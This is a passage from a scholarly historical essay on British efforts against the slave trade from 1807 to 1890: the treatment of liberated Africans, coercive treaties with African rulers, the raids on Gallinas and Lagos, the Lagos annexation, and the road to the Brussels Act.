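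Apprentices chopped wood, carried water and goods, pounded rice, rowed fishing boats and beat laundry. Some joined a household that spoke their language and treated them as family, and a few prospered. Others suffered violence, including sexual abuse. Hannah Kilham, a missionary teacher, feared in 1830 that some masters thought that paying the fee made the child their property, and that traders were taking children out of the colony to sell them again. Richards has found liberated Africans who were enslaved again outside Sierra Leone and needed a second rescue.

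Apprentices could take complaints to the Liberated African Department, the office that had placed them. A boy named William reported that his master, John Wade Miller, had given him no food for nearly two days. When he took some pudding from the pantry, Miller flogged him and rubbed salt into the wounds. The department's assistant superintendent and a medical officer sent their evidence to the Vice-Admiralty court, which cancelled the indenture after five months. When the department could not substantiate another apprentice's complaint of neglect, he got a month in a house of correction for making a "false representation".

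So a freed captive could sometimes use British law against a master. But William won because Miller had punished him excessively. He could hardly have objected to apprenticeship itself, since the Act of 1807 authorised it. In 1832 Governor Alexander Findlay suggested appointing a guardian for the apprentices, which suggests they had none.

### Soldiers, villagers and people who went home

Recruiters took 2,211 of the 7,833 people who reached Freetown before 1816, including over a hundred women and girls. Most men under thirty had to enlist, usually in the West India regiments, which until 1807 had filled their ranks mainly with slaves. The army alone may have taken 12,000 over the whole period. These conscripts received pay and, despite the wording of the Act, pensions. Some former soldiers returned to Sierra Leone after the Napoleonic Wars and founded villages, including one they called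 Waterloo.

Most other adults went to villages around Freetown. By 1820 there were twenty, often settled by people from the same ship who spoke the same language. The soil was poor and wages were low, but villagers could farm, trade, look for paid work or leave. A few became substantial merchants. Domingues da Silva and colleagues think these communities came closer than any other outcome to what the captives wanted, though they call them a distant second best to going home.

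Going home was realistic mainly for people from nearby. About 22,000 of the liberated Africans had begun their voyage on the coast around Sierra Leone, and Domingues da Silva and colleagues suppose that perhaps half of them left. Clerks noted that the people missing from one early list had "deserted to native towns". More than four in five captives came from much farther away, but in 1839 a group of Yoruba speakers became the first to sail from Freetown back to Badagry, in what is now Nigeria.

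### Shipped on to the sugar colonies

Captives who landed in the British Caribbean had fewer options from the start. Fourteen-year apprenticeships were normal in Tortola and the Bahamas until 1828, and few apprentices learned a trade. One squadron commander illegally sent 107 people to work on his own sugar estate in Trinidad, and nobody challenged him. Apprenticeship differed from slavery in that it usually ended after a set time, children did not inherit it, and masters could not put women to field work.

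After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, former slaves left the plantations when they could, and planters wanted replacements. In the early 1840s the government invited liberated Africans who had settled in Sierra Leone to go to Jamaica, Trinidad or British Guiana (now Guyana) on one-year contracts, with a free passage home after five years. Bad reports soon came back from the Caribbean, and people stopped volunteering.

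Officials then began to send new arrivals instead. They often decided this before people had left the slave ship, and they cut off food to those who refused to go. Between 1842 and 1863 they sent more than 30,000 people from Sierra Leone, St Helena and Rio de Janeiro to the main sugar colonies. Domingues da Silva and colleagues call all of this migration involuntary. They say that at first sight it differed little from the French practice of buying slaves on the African coast and selling them as contract labourers in the colonies. People in the British colonies could at least change employers, and several hundred returned to Sierra Leone, although the government often broke its promise of a passage. The new workers lowered the wages that planters had to pay.

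### Cuba and Brazil

Liberated Africans in Cuba and Brazil lived where slavery was still legal and most black workers were slaves. According to Nelson's *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World* (2015), the authorities hired them out, largely to influential people, or put them to work on roads, in factories and in mines. Their terms were supposed to last at least five to seven years in Cuba and fourteen in Brazil, but often lasted much longer. In LSE's *Bonds of freedom* (2025), an interview about his book, Richards says that some plantation owners could ask for workers directly from the judges who heard the capture cases.

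A Brazilian law of 1831 required the government to send captives back to Africa. It never did, and because the law set no limit on their service, the government made people rescued after that date work indefinitely. Some of them built Rio's first public prison. In 1853 the government freed those who worked for private employers, and in 1864 it freed the rest. In Cuba, liberated Africans lacked even the slave's right to buy their freedom. Successive governors freed just over 2,000 of the 10,799 who had landed there. The others, except those who had left for British colonies, had to wait until at least 1870. Richards found that some worked on the railway from Havana to the sugar plantations, which expanded sugar exports and so made Cuba more dependent on slaves.

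Workers usually got out of their service by petitioning, and they had to prove how long they had served. Richards noticed that several seemingly separate petitions had the same date and wording. People from the same ship were vouching for one another. In Cuba, a woman recorded as Librada petitioned for herself and her son Alfredo. He was legally free as the child of a liberated African, but she had no papers to prove it, and black children without papers risked being kidnapped. Successful petitioners still did not gain citizenship or property rights.

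### Rescue or labour control?

The evidence that rescue brought real freedom comes mainly from Sierra Leone. Life on a farm outside Freetown was much better than a lifetime on a Cuban sugar estate. The historian David Northrup, whom Anderson quotes, writes that captives had "greater freedom" in Sierra Leone than in the Americas because they could build communities without a slave master's coercion. Anderson largely agrees, but adds that missionaries restricted that freedom by trying to stamp out Islam and African religions. Children also got some schooling, with 2,104 attending in January 1819.

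On the other view, Britain and its treaty partners turned rescued people into a workforce they could direct. Richards's *The bonds of freedom* describes people who were "liberated" from slave ships and then forced into bonded labour, from 1807 to 1880. Anderson concludes that apprenticeship in Sierra Leone was primarily exploitative, and that unpaid children helped make some of Freetown's merchants rich. Following Padraic Scanlan, another historian of the colony, Anderson also points out in his book that scholars have studied the abolitionist campaign far more than how officials put abolition into practice. This may help explain why the more favourable view lasted so long.

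Domingues da Silva and colleagues offer a good objection to the idea that Britain rescued people to get labour for its sugar colonies. Britain had some control over what happened to 156,000 of the people who landed, but only 46,500 of them worked in the Caribbean export trades. A government that mainly wanted plantation workers would have sent more people to the plantations. But the comparison leaves out the soldiers and the apprentices in Freetown, so it understates how many people had to work for someone they had not chosen. The freedom of the Sierra Leone villages was also mostly for adults, and more than a third of the arrivals were children.

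The two views conflict less than they seem to, because neither the Act of 1807 nor the instructions of 1808 provided for the villages. The Act applied equally in Freetown and Tortola. Domingues da Silva and colleagues attribute the different results to Sierra Leone's spare land and lack of a large export crop, and to the captives there, who could walk away. Once the sugar colonies' demand for workers reached Freetown in the 1840s, new arrivals there also lost much of that choice.

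## Treaties with African rulers and the use of force on land

From about 1840, British officers tried to cut off the supply of captives on shore as well as stop slavers at sea. They asked African rulers to sign treaties banning the export of slaves and expelling the foreign dealers, and in some places they landed and burned the dealers' depots. Britain and France eventually made more than 150 such treaties in sub-Saharan Africa.

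### Lagos and the United States

On 1 January 1852, on board the British warship *Penelope*, King Akitoye of Lagos and two of his chiefs signed a treaty against the slave trade. Smith (1978), in *The Lagos Consulate 1851-1861*, reprints it and explains that it was the usual printed draft with three articles added. The navy had put Akitoye on his throne a few days earlier by bombarding the town. The *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* of April 1862, which finally let British officers search American ships, had the same purpose but very different terms:

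| | United States, 1862 | Lagos, 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Search and seizure | Each navy may search the other's merchant ships, in set zones and never in the other's territorial waters | British officers may seize Lagos boats "found anywhere" slaving |
| Courts | Three courts, with equal numbers from each country | None |
| Wrongful seizure | The captor's government pays the losses within a year of the verdict | No provision |
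| After a breach | The wronged government may demand reparation, and the other must punish an officer at fault | Britain may stop the trade by force on Lagos territory, and the king faces "a severe act of displeasure" from the Queen |
| Other duties | None | Free trade for British subjects, protection for missionaries, no human sacrifice |
| Exit | Either side may leave after ten years, with a year's notice | None, and the ban on exports is "for ever" |

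The contrast is partly explained by the fact that American slavers were ships at sea, while Lagos had a slave market on shore, so Britain wanted rights on land there. But a British captain could not have acted against a slaver fitting out in New York harbour, and the owner of a Lagos canoe needed a court as much as the owner of an American ship did.

Other rulers got similar terms. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger signed a treaty with the chief of Aboh. *William Allen's Narrative of the 1841 Niger expedition* reproduces the text, which gave the chief 48 hours to pass a law putting the treaty into effect. Only the Queen could approve or change the treaty. If the chief broke it, he would face her "severe displeasure" and lose the duties it granted him.

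Some agreements were more balanced. In 1837 the governor of Sierra Leone signed a convention with fifteen neighbouring chiefs and promised them yearly payments. The chiefs agreed to keep the trade roads open and to return any liberated African who had been kidnapped or was being held for a debt. In exchange, the governor promised to send back the chiefs' own slaves if they escaped to Freetown. The chiefs got these reciprocal terms because the colony often depended on rice that slaves grew outside its borders, so it had good reason to avoid a quarrel.

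### Status or strength?

In *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy*, Keene (2007) compares Britain's treaties with European states, the new American republics, Muslim rulers in northern and eastern Africa and "Native Chiefs" on the west coast. He argues that the treaties differed partly because Britain bargained with strong countries and dictated to weak ones, but that the decisive factor was a legal doctrine that had emerged in the late eighteenth century. This doctrine combined positivism, here the view that treaties are an important source of international law, with a division of the world into a "family of civilized nations" and "barbarous peoples".

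European lawyers recognised that states they considered civilised had rights, such as control of their own waters and freedom from search in peacetime, and that these states lost only the rights they signed away. The lawyers recognised few rights for African rulers, so those who drafted treaties with these rulers would have had little to protect.

Portugal and Brazil make a good test of whether strength decided the terms of a treaty, because Europeans counted both as civilised and both were far weaker than Britain at sea. Both got a mutual right of search and judges of their own, and Brazil also got a time limit. These terms support Keene, because if strength had decided them, both countries should have got something like the Lagos treaty.

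Later events support him less. When Portugal and Brazil obstructed the treaties, Britain tried their ships in its own courts, and in 1850 it seized slave ships inside Brazilian harbours. The government's lawyers had advised that April that existing legislation set no limits on where the navy could capture Brazilian slave ships, ignoring the customary rule that a state controls the sea within three miles of its coast. A Brazilian judge at Paranaguá called the seizures "true piracy".

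A weak country's status still affected what it could do about British force. Brazil and Portugal had access to claims commissions or arbitrators, which no chief on the African coast had. Brazil could contest captures in the mixed courts, and in 1858 Brazilians took 98 claims for wrongful capture to a joint commission, but the commission broke down two years later. Portugal did better over Bolama, an island off what is now Guinea-Bissau that both Britain and Portugal claimed. A British lieutenant landed there in 1838, replaced the Portuguese flag with a British one and carried off 206 slaves. In 1870 the United States, acting as arbitrator, awarded the island to Portugal.

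So Keene seems right about the form of the treaties, but strength is a better guide to whether Britain kept to them once they became inconvenient. Burroughs (2015), in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, cites research by the historian Robin Law suggesting that the West African agreements laid the groundwork for colonial expansion by discriminating against the sovereign rights of "uncivilised" peoples.

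### Gallinas, 1840

Smith quotes an estimate that the Gallinas river, south-east of Sierra Leone, exported 12,000 to 15,000 slaves a year. In 1840 the British navy was blockading the river, which also stopped the local chiefs from buying grain along the coast. King Siaka and the powerful Rogers family complained to Richard Doherty, the governor of Sierra Leone. They wrote that "although we are Africans", the law of nations still applied, and it did not allow Britain to blockade a foreign port in peacetime. Spanish slave dealers may have drafted the letter for them, but the argument was respectable and close to Sir William Scott's reasoning in *Le Louis*.

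Doherty's own grievance concerned Fry Norman, a liberated African who worked as a washerwoman in Sierra Leone. She had gone to the Gallinas to collect a debt, and Siaka's son, Prince Manna, was holding her because the man she had once served as an apprentice owed him money. In October Doherty ordered Joseph Denman, the naval officer who had crossed the Atlantic on the *Maria da Gloria*, to get her back, by force if necessary. The governor had no formal duty to intervene, since liberated Africans in Sierra Leone did not become British subjects until 1853.

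Denman negotiated Norman's release. He then burned a Spanish dealer's barracoons, the enclosures where dealers kept captives until a ship came, and took 841 people to Freetown to be freed. He also extracted treaties from Siaka and Manna, which neither Doherty nor the Foreign Office had authorised.

The Spectator printed part of Denman's agreement with King Siaka in 1895. It justified the raid as a defence of Siaka's sovereignty. According to the agreement, the white dealers had stopped British boats in distress from taking refuge in the king's waters, "in violation of his dignity and of his rights", and someone had enslaved a Sierra Leone boy. Siaka therefore undertook to destroy the dealers' premises and hand over their slaves. He had earlier protested that British force was illegal, but now appeared to be requesting it. The chiefs later said that Denman had made them sign at gunpoint.

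Doherty was pleased with the results. In the correspondence collected as *Denman's action at the Gallinas River*, he reported that feeling against the Spaniards was now so strong that many of them had fled to Denman's ship. They reached Freetown destitute, and Doherty had to feed them at public expense.

One of the dealers, Burón, sued Denman in an English court for the loss of his property. Sullivan records that a letter from Lord Aberdeen, questioning whether the raid was legal, became public by accident in 1842 and set the campaign back. Nevertheless, according to Hansard, the Attorney General told the Commons in December 1847 that he was defending Denman in the case on the government's instructions.

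According to The Spectator, Denman argued at the trial in February 1848 that he had followed orders, that Siaka's treaty authorised him and that neither he nor his men had done the burning. The reporter thought the evidence about Gallinas "ludicrous". The king's authority did not seem very imposing, and the witnesses could give the lawyers only the vaguest notions of local law.

Denman won because the government had approved his conduct afterwards. This approval made the raid an act of state, meaning an act of government policy abroad for which a foreigner cannot sue the officer. Perreau-Saussine (2008) discusses the case under the heading of acts of state that are legally defensible because they are just. But the rule would also protect an officer who carried out an unjust raid, if ministers approved of it. Whereas Scott had required the navy in 1817 to have a treaty before stopping a French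 slaver at sea, after 1848 an officer who burned a foreigner's property on the African coast needed only his own government's approval to be safe in an English court.

Commodore Hotham had to attack the barracoons at Gallinas again in 1849, so the naval historian whom Smith quotes overstates the raid's effect in saying that it "decisively checked" the trade there.

### The Sherbro expedition, 1845

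On 20 December 1844 Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp told a magistrate in Freetown that they had each been through the slave trade twice. The navy had freed them from slave ships years before, and they had served apprenticeships in Sierra Leone. Peters and Mering had then gone south to work in the canoe trade around Sherbro and the Gallinas, while Sharp had gone to a farm in the Mende country. Peters's captors sold him for ivory. Mering's captors accused him of damaging property, and Sharp's held him as compensation because an acquaintance of Sharp's had taken another man's wife.

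A Spanish dealer called Louis bought all three and ignored their protests that they were the Queen's subjects. When Elizabeth Eastman, another resident of the colony, tried to help Peters, Louis flogged her so badly that people thought she might have died. He put the men on the *Engañador* with 345 others. A British vessel captured the ship, and the mixed commission in Freetown declared them free again.

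William Fergusson, the lieutenant-governor, was a Jamaican-born surgeon of mixed race who had treated liberated Africans for years. He demanded an explanation from Harry Tucker, the chief in whose territory Louis traded, and found his answer unsatisfactory. In January he authorised Commodore William Jones to use force. Jones entered the Gallinas on 4 February with 286 men, burned the barracoon of a dealer who had admitted branding Peters, and destroyed three towns to punish the Rogers family. Three local people died and fourteen were wounded.

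Jones then spent three weeks arguing with the chiefs. They denied that the treaties of 1840 obliged them to expel every Spaniard, and said that treaties signed at gunpoint were void anyway. Tucker maintained that the "country laws", which bound everyone in his chiefdom, had permitted Eastman's flogging. Prince Manna, whom Mering accused of selling him, asked for a "jury" trial at which Mering would have to accuse him in person.

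They refused to sign a new treaty but agreed in principle to pay compensation. They first offered the value of ten slaves, half in goods such as muskets, tobacco and cloth and half in slaves. Jones turned this down because his government could not treat human beings as money. By June, Tucker had compensated Eastman, who had survived, with iron bars, cloth and the release of five slaves, who went to Freetown. This payment seems little different from the offer Jones had rejected, except that Tucker freed the people first.

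The testimony of Peters, Mering and Sharp had started these events, so freed captives could sometimes prompt the navy to act, but they could not count on it. In 1850 liberated Africans in Rio de Janeiro's prison wrote to the British consul that they had served nineteen years instead of fourteen and were "slaves until death". The consul filed the letters, although British warships were attacking slavers in Brazilian harbours that same year.

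Force was also a poor way to recover individuals. Between 1845 and 1862 the governors of Sierra Leone negotiated with chiefs at least forty times and recovered at least 120 people, usually in exchange for a present. The chiefs could treat these presents as gifts between equals. In 1860 John McFoy escaped from the town of Malaghea after thirty years as a slave there. Its king agreed to send McFoy's children after him, and the governor sent the king £10. In 1855 the British had sent 150 men to the same town to demand compensation for damaged property. The men burned most of the town and violated the king's flag of truce, but thirty of them drowned and another thirty-two were killed, captured or missing. To get the prisoners back, the governor had to drop his demand for compensation, and he lost his job.

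### The war for Lagos

Lagos was a small island kingdom beside one of the few openings from the Atlantic into the lagoons behind the coast. By the 1840s it was the centre of the slave trade in the western part of the region. Akitoye became king in 1841 and, against his chiefs' advice, invited home his nephew Kosoko, who had already fought one war for the crown. In 1845 Kosoko besieged the palace for about three weeks, drove Akitoye out and took the throne. Akitoye settled at Badagry, down the lagoon, among British missionaries and traders.

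Smith finds no sign that Akitoye opposed the slave trade before he lost his throne, though the missionaries presented him to London as a martyr for abolition. During his reign, the Brazilian dealer Domingo Martinez was said to have made between one and two million dollars at Lagos. Martinez also backed Akitoye's attempts to return in 1846 and 1848. But Kosoko controlled the town and had the slave dealers' support, so Akitoye needed a different ally. In August 1845 the British at Badagry passed on his promise to give up the trade in return for help.

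The Egba, whose capital Abeokuta lay inland, wanted the same intervention because Dahomey, a powerful kingdom to the west, threatened them and because enemies controlled their routes to the sea. Their chiefs wrote to the British consul, John Beecroft, that Lagos, Porto Novo and Dahomey wanted to cut them off from "our friends the English". Early in 1850 Lord Palmerston heard much the same from a missionary deputation and from a merchant, Thomas Hutton.

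In February 1851 Palmerston told Beecroft to propose a treaty to Kosoko. If Kosoko seemed likely to refuse, Beecroft was to remind him "that Lagos is near the sea", that England's ships and cannon were on the sea, and that he had a competitor for his throne. Beecroft met Kosoko on 20 November, and Kosoko answered that he did not want the friendship of the English.

Five days later Beecroft went in under a white flag with 306 sailors and marines. Kosoko's men fired on them. Beecroft called this an outrage, though Smith points out that one could well accuse the British of misusing the flag. The steamer ran aground, two officers died, and the force withdrew. It returned in late December with more ships, supported by about 630 of Akitoye's men who had marched along the shore. After two days of fighting, during which a rocket blew up the king's powder store, Kosoko's people were leaving in canoes.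 The fighting killed fifteen British sailors and marines and an unrecorded number of Lagosians. In a dispatch printed in The Gazette's *Capture of Lagos*, Commodore Bruce reported the "utter destruction" of Kosoko's town and the installation of "the friendly chief Akitoye". Palmerston's successor told Beecroft that he should have reminded Kosoko of British power without starting a war, but also praised his zeal.

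### Slaves, palm oil or the succession?

The official reason for the attack was the slave trade. The historian J. F. A. Ajayi called this at best a half-truth and argued that Britain also wanted control of a trade from which it had been excluded, mainly in palm oil. British manufacturers used the oil in soap and to lubricate machines. Robert Gavin went further, writing that for Palmerston ending the slave trade was simply a means of expanding British commerce.

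Smith rejects Gavin's view because Britain's trade with Africa was small and Palmerston had spent much of his career working against the slave trade. The documents mostly support Smith on Palmerston, but they make antislavery and commercial motives hard to separate. Palmerston and the missionaries thought that Africans would stop selling slaves only if they could sell something else. A minister who cared only about slavery would therefore have asked for the same free-trade article as one who cared only about palm oil. The motives are easier to tell apart among people on the coast, where Hutton had a business to protect.

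The timing is a problem for the official explanation. Brazil had begun to close its market in 1850, and the missionaries reported that the price of a slave at Lagos had fallen from $60 to $45. Smith answers that Cuban demand then pushed prices to record highs. This demand was a reasonable ground for action in late 1851, even if Kosoko had lost his best customers.

According to Smith, both older colonial historians and their critics have neglected the Lagos succession dispute. He declines to guess whether Britain would have attacked a united Lagos. It might have, since the navy attacked Gallinas without any rival king to install there. The dispute probably mattered more for what happened after the attack. The navy left Gallinas once it had burned the barracoons, but at Lagos it had a king to protect from Kosoko, who was still only a canoe journey away. Within a decade a Foreign Office official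 was calling the consul the "de facto ruler".

### From ally to colony

Kosoko had lost the war but still obtained good terms from Britain. From his new base at Epe on the eastern lagoon he remained enough of a threat that in September 1854 the British consul made an agreement with him. Kosoko gave up the slave trade and promised not to attack Lagos. In return, Britain recognised Palma as his port, where he could tax palm oil and ivory, and paid him a thousand dollars a year for life. Unlike most of the printed treaties, this one gave an African ruler an income.

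Lagos still dealt with other countries. The *Compact by King and Chiefs of Lagos, 1854*, an agreement with the United States, opens with an American commodore complimenting the king for doing all he could against the slave trade. The agreement ended on 6 August 1861, the day Britain took the kingdom.

By then Dosunmu was on the throne. In June 1861 the foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, wrote that Britain had to occupy Lagos to suppress the slave trade completely, support lawful commerce and check the king of Dahomey. Palmerston, now prime minister, also worried that the French would be "beforehand with us" if Britain waited. French agents were recruiting contract labourers in West Africa on terms close to slavery, so this fear too was partly about the slave trade. France agreed in July to recruit in British India instead, but Britain had already sent the order to take Lagos, and Palmerston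 showed no regret.

William McCoskry, a merchant serving as acting consul, carried out the order. He also held the contract to collect the kingdom's customs duties. On 30 July he and Commander Bedingfeld explained the plan to Dosunmu on board a warship. When the king and his chiefs hesitated, the two men said they would take possession on 6 August whatever he answered. Dosunmu later told the Queen that they had threatened to open fire. Bedingfeld said only that his marines had stood outside the palace, "near enough, if wanted".

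Dosunmu signed the *Treaty with Lagos, 1861*, in which he grants his kingdom to the Queen so that she may better "assist, defend, and protect the inhabitants of Lagos", end the slave trade and prevent Dahomey's wars. In the text that Smith prints, he does so "freely, fully, entirely, and absolutely". He kept his title and could still settle disputes among Lagosians. In 1862 he exchanged his customs revenue, worth about £1,800, for a pension of about £1,030, and Kosoko returned to Lagos with a pension of £400.

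Smith argues persuasively that the officials were sincere. The Atlantic trade was nearly over by 1861, but they could not know that, and Bedingfeld was reporting new shipments from elsewhere on the coast when he announced the annexation. But their sincerity does not show that suppressing the slave trade required annexation, since Dosunmu was already an ally and Britain's complaint was mostly about what his neighbours might do.

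The cession also covered less than it seemed to. *Cultural Negotiations and Treaty Making* (Ibhawoh, 2013) describes how a Lagos claimant called Tijani later took a land case to the Privy Council in London. He argued that the land belonged to communities, with chiefs as trustees, so the king had "nothing to transfer". The judges awarded him compensation as a trustee and held that the cession had left the inhabitants' property rights intact.

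### Allies and refusals

Some African rulers acted against slavery without a British treaty requiring it. Rossi (2024) notes in *The Abolition of Slavery in Africa's Legal Histories* that several passed laws against slavery or the slave trade before any colonial occupation. They responded to local intellectuals and people of slave descent as well as to foreign pressure. Historians have studied these laws far less than European campaigns.

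The Egba helped bring the British to Lagos and benefited from their help for about ten years. Their ally Akitoye regained his throne, and trade reached them through Lagos. But after Britain annexed Lagos, Russell told the new colony's officials that Britain had "no predilections" among the peoples of the interior. The Egba now had the British as neighbours, but the British had no particular obligation to take their side.

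King Ghezo of Dahomey sold captives through the port of Whydah. British envoys tried several times in the 1840s to get an agreement from him and failed, as did Beecroft in 1850. The navy received orders to blockade Ghezo's coast from January 1852, but it did not try to replace him as it had replaced Kosoko. Europeans thought Dahomey at least as barbarous as Lagos, so Keene's distinction cannot explain the difference. Ghezo had a large army and a capital well inland, whereas Kosoko's palace was within range of a steamer. Britain annexed Lagos in 1861 to check Dahomey.

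## The Brussels Act of 1890: how it was made and what it said

By the late 1860s the Atlantic slave trade had ended, and British campaigners turned to the east coast of Africa. Dealers there shipped captives in dhows, Indian Ocean sailing boats, to Arabia, the Persian Gulf and the clove plantations of Zanzibar. Many of the captives came from around Lake Nyasa, hundreds of miles from the nearest warship. In 1873 Britain tried to stop this trade with a treaty and the threat of a blockade. By 1890 the powers had agreed that the best way to stop it was to occupy and govern the interior.

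### Zanzibar closes its market

Zanzibar was an island sultanate whose rulers came from an Omani family and claimed a long stretch of the mainland coast. They had already signed treaties with Britain against exporting slaves to Arabia, but their subjects could still carry slaves between the sultan's ports. This gave smugglers cover, because a dhow taking captives to Arabia looked much like one taking them to Zanzibar.

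Sir Bartle Frere, a former governor of Bombay, arrived in Zanzibar in January 1873 to demand a complete ban on the slave trade. A hurricane had destroyed most of the island's clove trees the year before, and Sultan Barghash refused, saying his subjects could not afford a ban. Frere left without a treaty. In June the British consul, John Kirk, threatened a naval blockade unless Barghash signed, and he signed on the 5th.

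Barghash agreed to stop all shipments of slaves by sea and to close every public slave market in his dominions, including the large one in Zanzibar town. Slavery itself stayed legal, so planters kept the slaves they had. As at Lagos, Britain got its treaty from a ruler whose palace was within range of its ships, though Barghash kept his throne.

Dealers adapted by marching captives along the coast. Barghash banned these caravans in 1876, again under British pressure, but he had little authority inland. This gave some evidence to people who argued that ships and coastal treaties could not stop slave raids in the interior.

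### The Berlin Act of 1885

The powers first agreed on action against the slave trade on land at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, although the slave trade was not on the agenda. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the French foreign minister, Jules Ferry, drew up the agenda. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, lists its three items: free trade on the Congo, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities for new claims on the African coast.

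According to Allain (2006), in *Fydor Martens and the Question of Slavery at the Brussels Conference*, the British delegates proposed declaring the slave trade a crime under the law of nations, which the courts of any civilised nation could try whatever the nationality of the accused. This would have removed the obstacle that had stopped Sir William Scott in *Le Louis*, but the other delegates would not go so far.

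The delegates at Berlin accepted two weaker articles, which eCampusOntario's *General Act of the Conference of Berlin Concerning the Congo* reprints. In Article 9 they stated that the law of nations, as the signatories recognised it, forbade the slave trade, and that the operations supplying it on land ought to be forbidden too. Governments with territory or influence in the "conventional basin of the Congo", a zone the delegates had extended far beyond the river's real basin to the Indian Ocean, promised that it would not serve as a market or route for slaves. In Article 6 the same governments promised to watch over the "conservation of the indigenous populations" and to strive to suppress slavery as well as the slave trade. Few earlier agreements between the powers had mentioned slavery itself, but a promise to strive left each government to judge its own efforts.

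Lawyers and historians disagree about whether the Berlin Act mattered. According to Craven, the legal scholar Antony Anghie thinks it silenced African claims to sovereignty and supplied an ideology of colonial rule, while the historian Sybil Crowe found its resolutions empty. She pointed out that the delegates promised free trade and philanthropy in the Congo, but monopoly and some of the worst brutality in colonial history followed. Craven argues that colonial rule resulted from the scheme for keeping central Africa open to all nations, although its declared purpose was to prevent colonisation.

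The slavery articles fit his argument well. A government could hardly close a slave route hundreds of miles inland without putting officials and soldiers there. The promise applied only to governments that had or would have sovereignty or influence in the region, so any government that took it seriously had a reason to extend its rule.

The powers also recognised the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of the Belgians ruled personally and separately from Belgium. Under Article 4, no government in the basin could charge import duties for twenty years. Leopold therefore had to administer a huge territory without revenue from those duties.

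### Cardinal Lavigerie's crusade

Charles Lavigerie, the Catholic archbishop of Algiers and Carthage, made opposition to the slave raids in the African interior a popular cause in Europe. He had founded a missionary order, the White Fathers, with stations near the great lakes. He opened his campaign at the church of Saint-Sulpice in Paris on 1 July 1888. According to the text reproduced in the Missionary Sisters of Our Lady of Africa's *A year with CML 200* (2025), he said that slavery in the African interior was becoming more horrible every day and that something could be done about it. He presented the campaign as the Church's third great struggle against slavery, which Pope Leo XIII had just begun with an encyclical.

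Lavigerie then spoke in London and Brussels, and his listeners founded societies to support him. The Belgian one had 700 members and 300,000 francs by January 1889. According to *The Tensions of Internationalism* (Laqua, 2011), many of the new societies had close ties to Catholic politics and missions but worked with the older, mostly Protestant groups in Britain. They held international congresses, read each other's periodicals and developed a shared language.

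Part of that language contrasted Western governments with "Arab" slave traders, a label that Europeans also gave to African Muslims. Laqua argues that such portrayals supported the idea of a civilising mission and so helped to legitimise imperial expansion. Lavigerie was sometimes more careful. In a passage printed in the Missionaries of Africa's *A Year with Cardinal Charles Martial Lavigerie* (2024), he said that slavery among Muslims had "a gentle character" compared with slavery in ancient times or in Europe's own colonies. In the same passage, three years after Berlin, he cited Articles 6 and 9 of the Berlin Act as "very clear texts", pointing to a promise that the governments had already made.

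He also wanted volunteers to fight the slavers in Africa. Allain records that he proposed a religious and military order for this, modelled on the Templars or the Knights of Malta. Sir Sidney Smith had brought a similar idea to Vienna in 1814, but it led only to a charity picnic. Lavigerie had far more money and public support, and governments with claims in Africa did not want private armies marching through territory they claimed.

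### The blockade of East Africa

While Lavigerie was touring Europe, a revolt broke out on the coast opposite Zanzibar. The sultan had leased the administration of the southern part of his mainland coast to a private firm, the German East Africa Company. Its agents arrived in August 1888, raised their own flag and began to take over the customs and the courts. Within weeks, townspeople, traders and men from inland had taken most of the coast from them. The best-known leader of the revolt was Abushiri bin Salim, a plantation owner.

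The rebels had taken up arms against a company that was seizing their towns, though some of them dealt in slaves and almost everyone of wealth or standing on the coast owned slaves. Bismarck presented the conflict as a fight against the slave trade, which helped him win the votes of Catholic members of the German parliament whom Lavigerie's campaign had moved. In January 1889 parliament granted two million marks for suppressing the slave trade and protecting German interests in East Africa. The money paid for an army of mostly African soldiers under Hermann von Wissmann, who put down the revolt and hanged Abushiri in December.

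Britain joined Germany in a naval blockade of the coast from December 1888 to October 1889. The two admirals declared it in the sultan's name, against the export of slaves and the import of weapons. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, did not much want to fight for a German company, but he also did not want Germany to act alone on a coast where Britain had its own claims. The ban on importing weapons was at least as useful to the Germans as the ban on exporting slaves, because it kept guns from the rebels. The powers combined restrictions on slaves and weapons again at Brussels.

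### Why Leopold sent the invitations

During Lavigerie's visit to London, somebody suggested a conference of the powers. The historian Suzanne Miers, whom Allain quotes, calls this "infinitely more practical and less hazardous" than a new order of crusading knights. The idea suited British ministers because opposition to the slave trade was popular with voters, Britain wanted to keep leading the cause, and a conference might channel Lavigerie's supporters into something governments could control.

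Salisbury's government asked Leopold to host the conference. An invitation from London would probably have looked to the French like another attempt to search their ships. *Brussels Declaration*, an encyclopedia entry, credits both Salisbury and the pope with the initiative, but the preamble to the Act mentions only an invitation from Leopold in agreement with Queen Victoria's government.

Leopold's interest was more practical, because the Congo state was running out of money and he could not charge import duties unless the powers that had signed the Berlin Act agreed to change it. A conference on the slave trade would bring them to his capital to discuss the cost of governing central Africa.

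### Who had a seat

The conference opened on 18 November 1889, and the delegates of seventeen governments signed the General Act on 2 July 1890. *General Act—Slave Trade*, on govinfo, prints the full text and the delegates' names. The signatories were twelve European governments, the Ottoman Empire, the United States, Persia, Zanzibar and the Congo Free State.

Two of the seventeen were therefore African states. Leopold had more allies among the delegates than any other ruler. Two Belgians, one of them a judge on Belgium's highest court, represented the Congo state. Two more delegates represented Leopold as king of the Belgians, and one of these, Baron Lambermont, presided over the conference. One of the American delegates, Henry Sanford, had earlier lobbied Washington to recognise Leopold's claims in the Congo.

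The sultan of Zanzibar, who took on new duties under the act, sent nobody from Zanzibar. Sir John Kirk, who had delivered the ultimatum of 1873, and William Goehring, the German consul-general in Amsterdam, signed for him as well as for their own governments, Britain and Germany. Those two governments were dividing up the sultan's dominions. On 1 July, the day before the signing, they had agreed that Britain could make Zanzibar a protectorate, a territory whose ruler stays in place while a foreign power controls its external affairs and often much else.

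Liberia and Ethiopia, though independent, did not sign, and neither did any ruler from the interior, where the powers meant to do most of their work. Non-signatories could join later under Article XCVIII, on whatever conditions the signatories set. Unlike in 1815, the signatories included an African ruler, but this gave Africans no more say than before.

### Britain and France bargain over searches

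Lord Vivian, the chief British delegate, told the conference on its second day that earlier congresses had settled the principles and that this one should find effective measures. He wanted the delegates to concentrate on the trade at sea. On 28 November he proposed a zone covering the Red Sea, the Persian Gulf and the African coast as far as the southern end of Mozambique. Warships would be allowed to detain suspected slavers anywhere in the zone, even in territorial waters, and take them before mixed tribunals.

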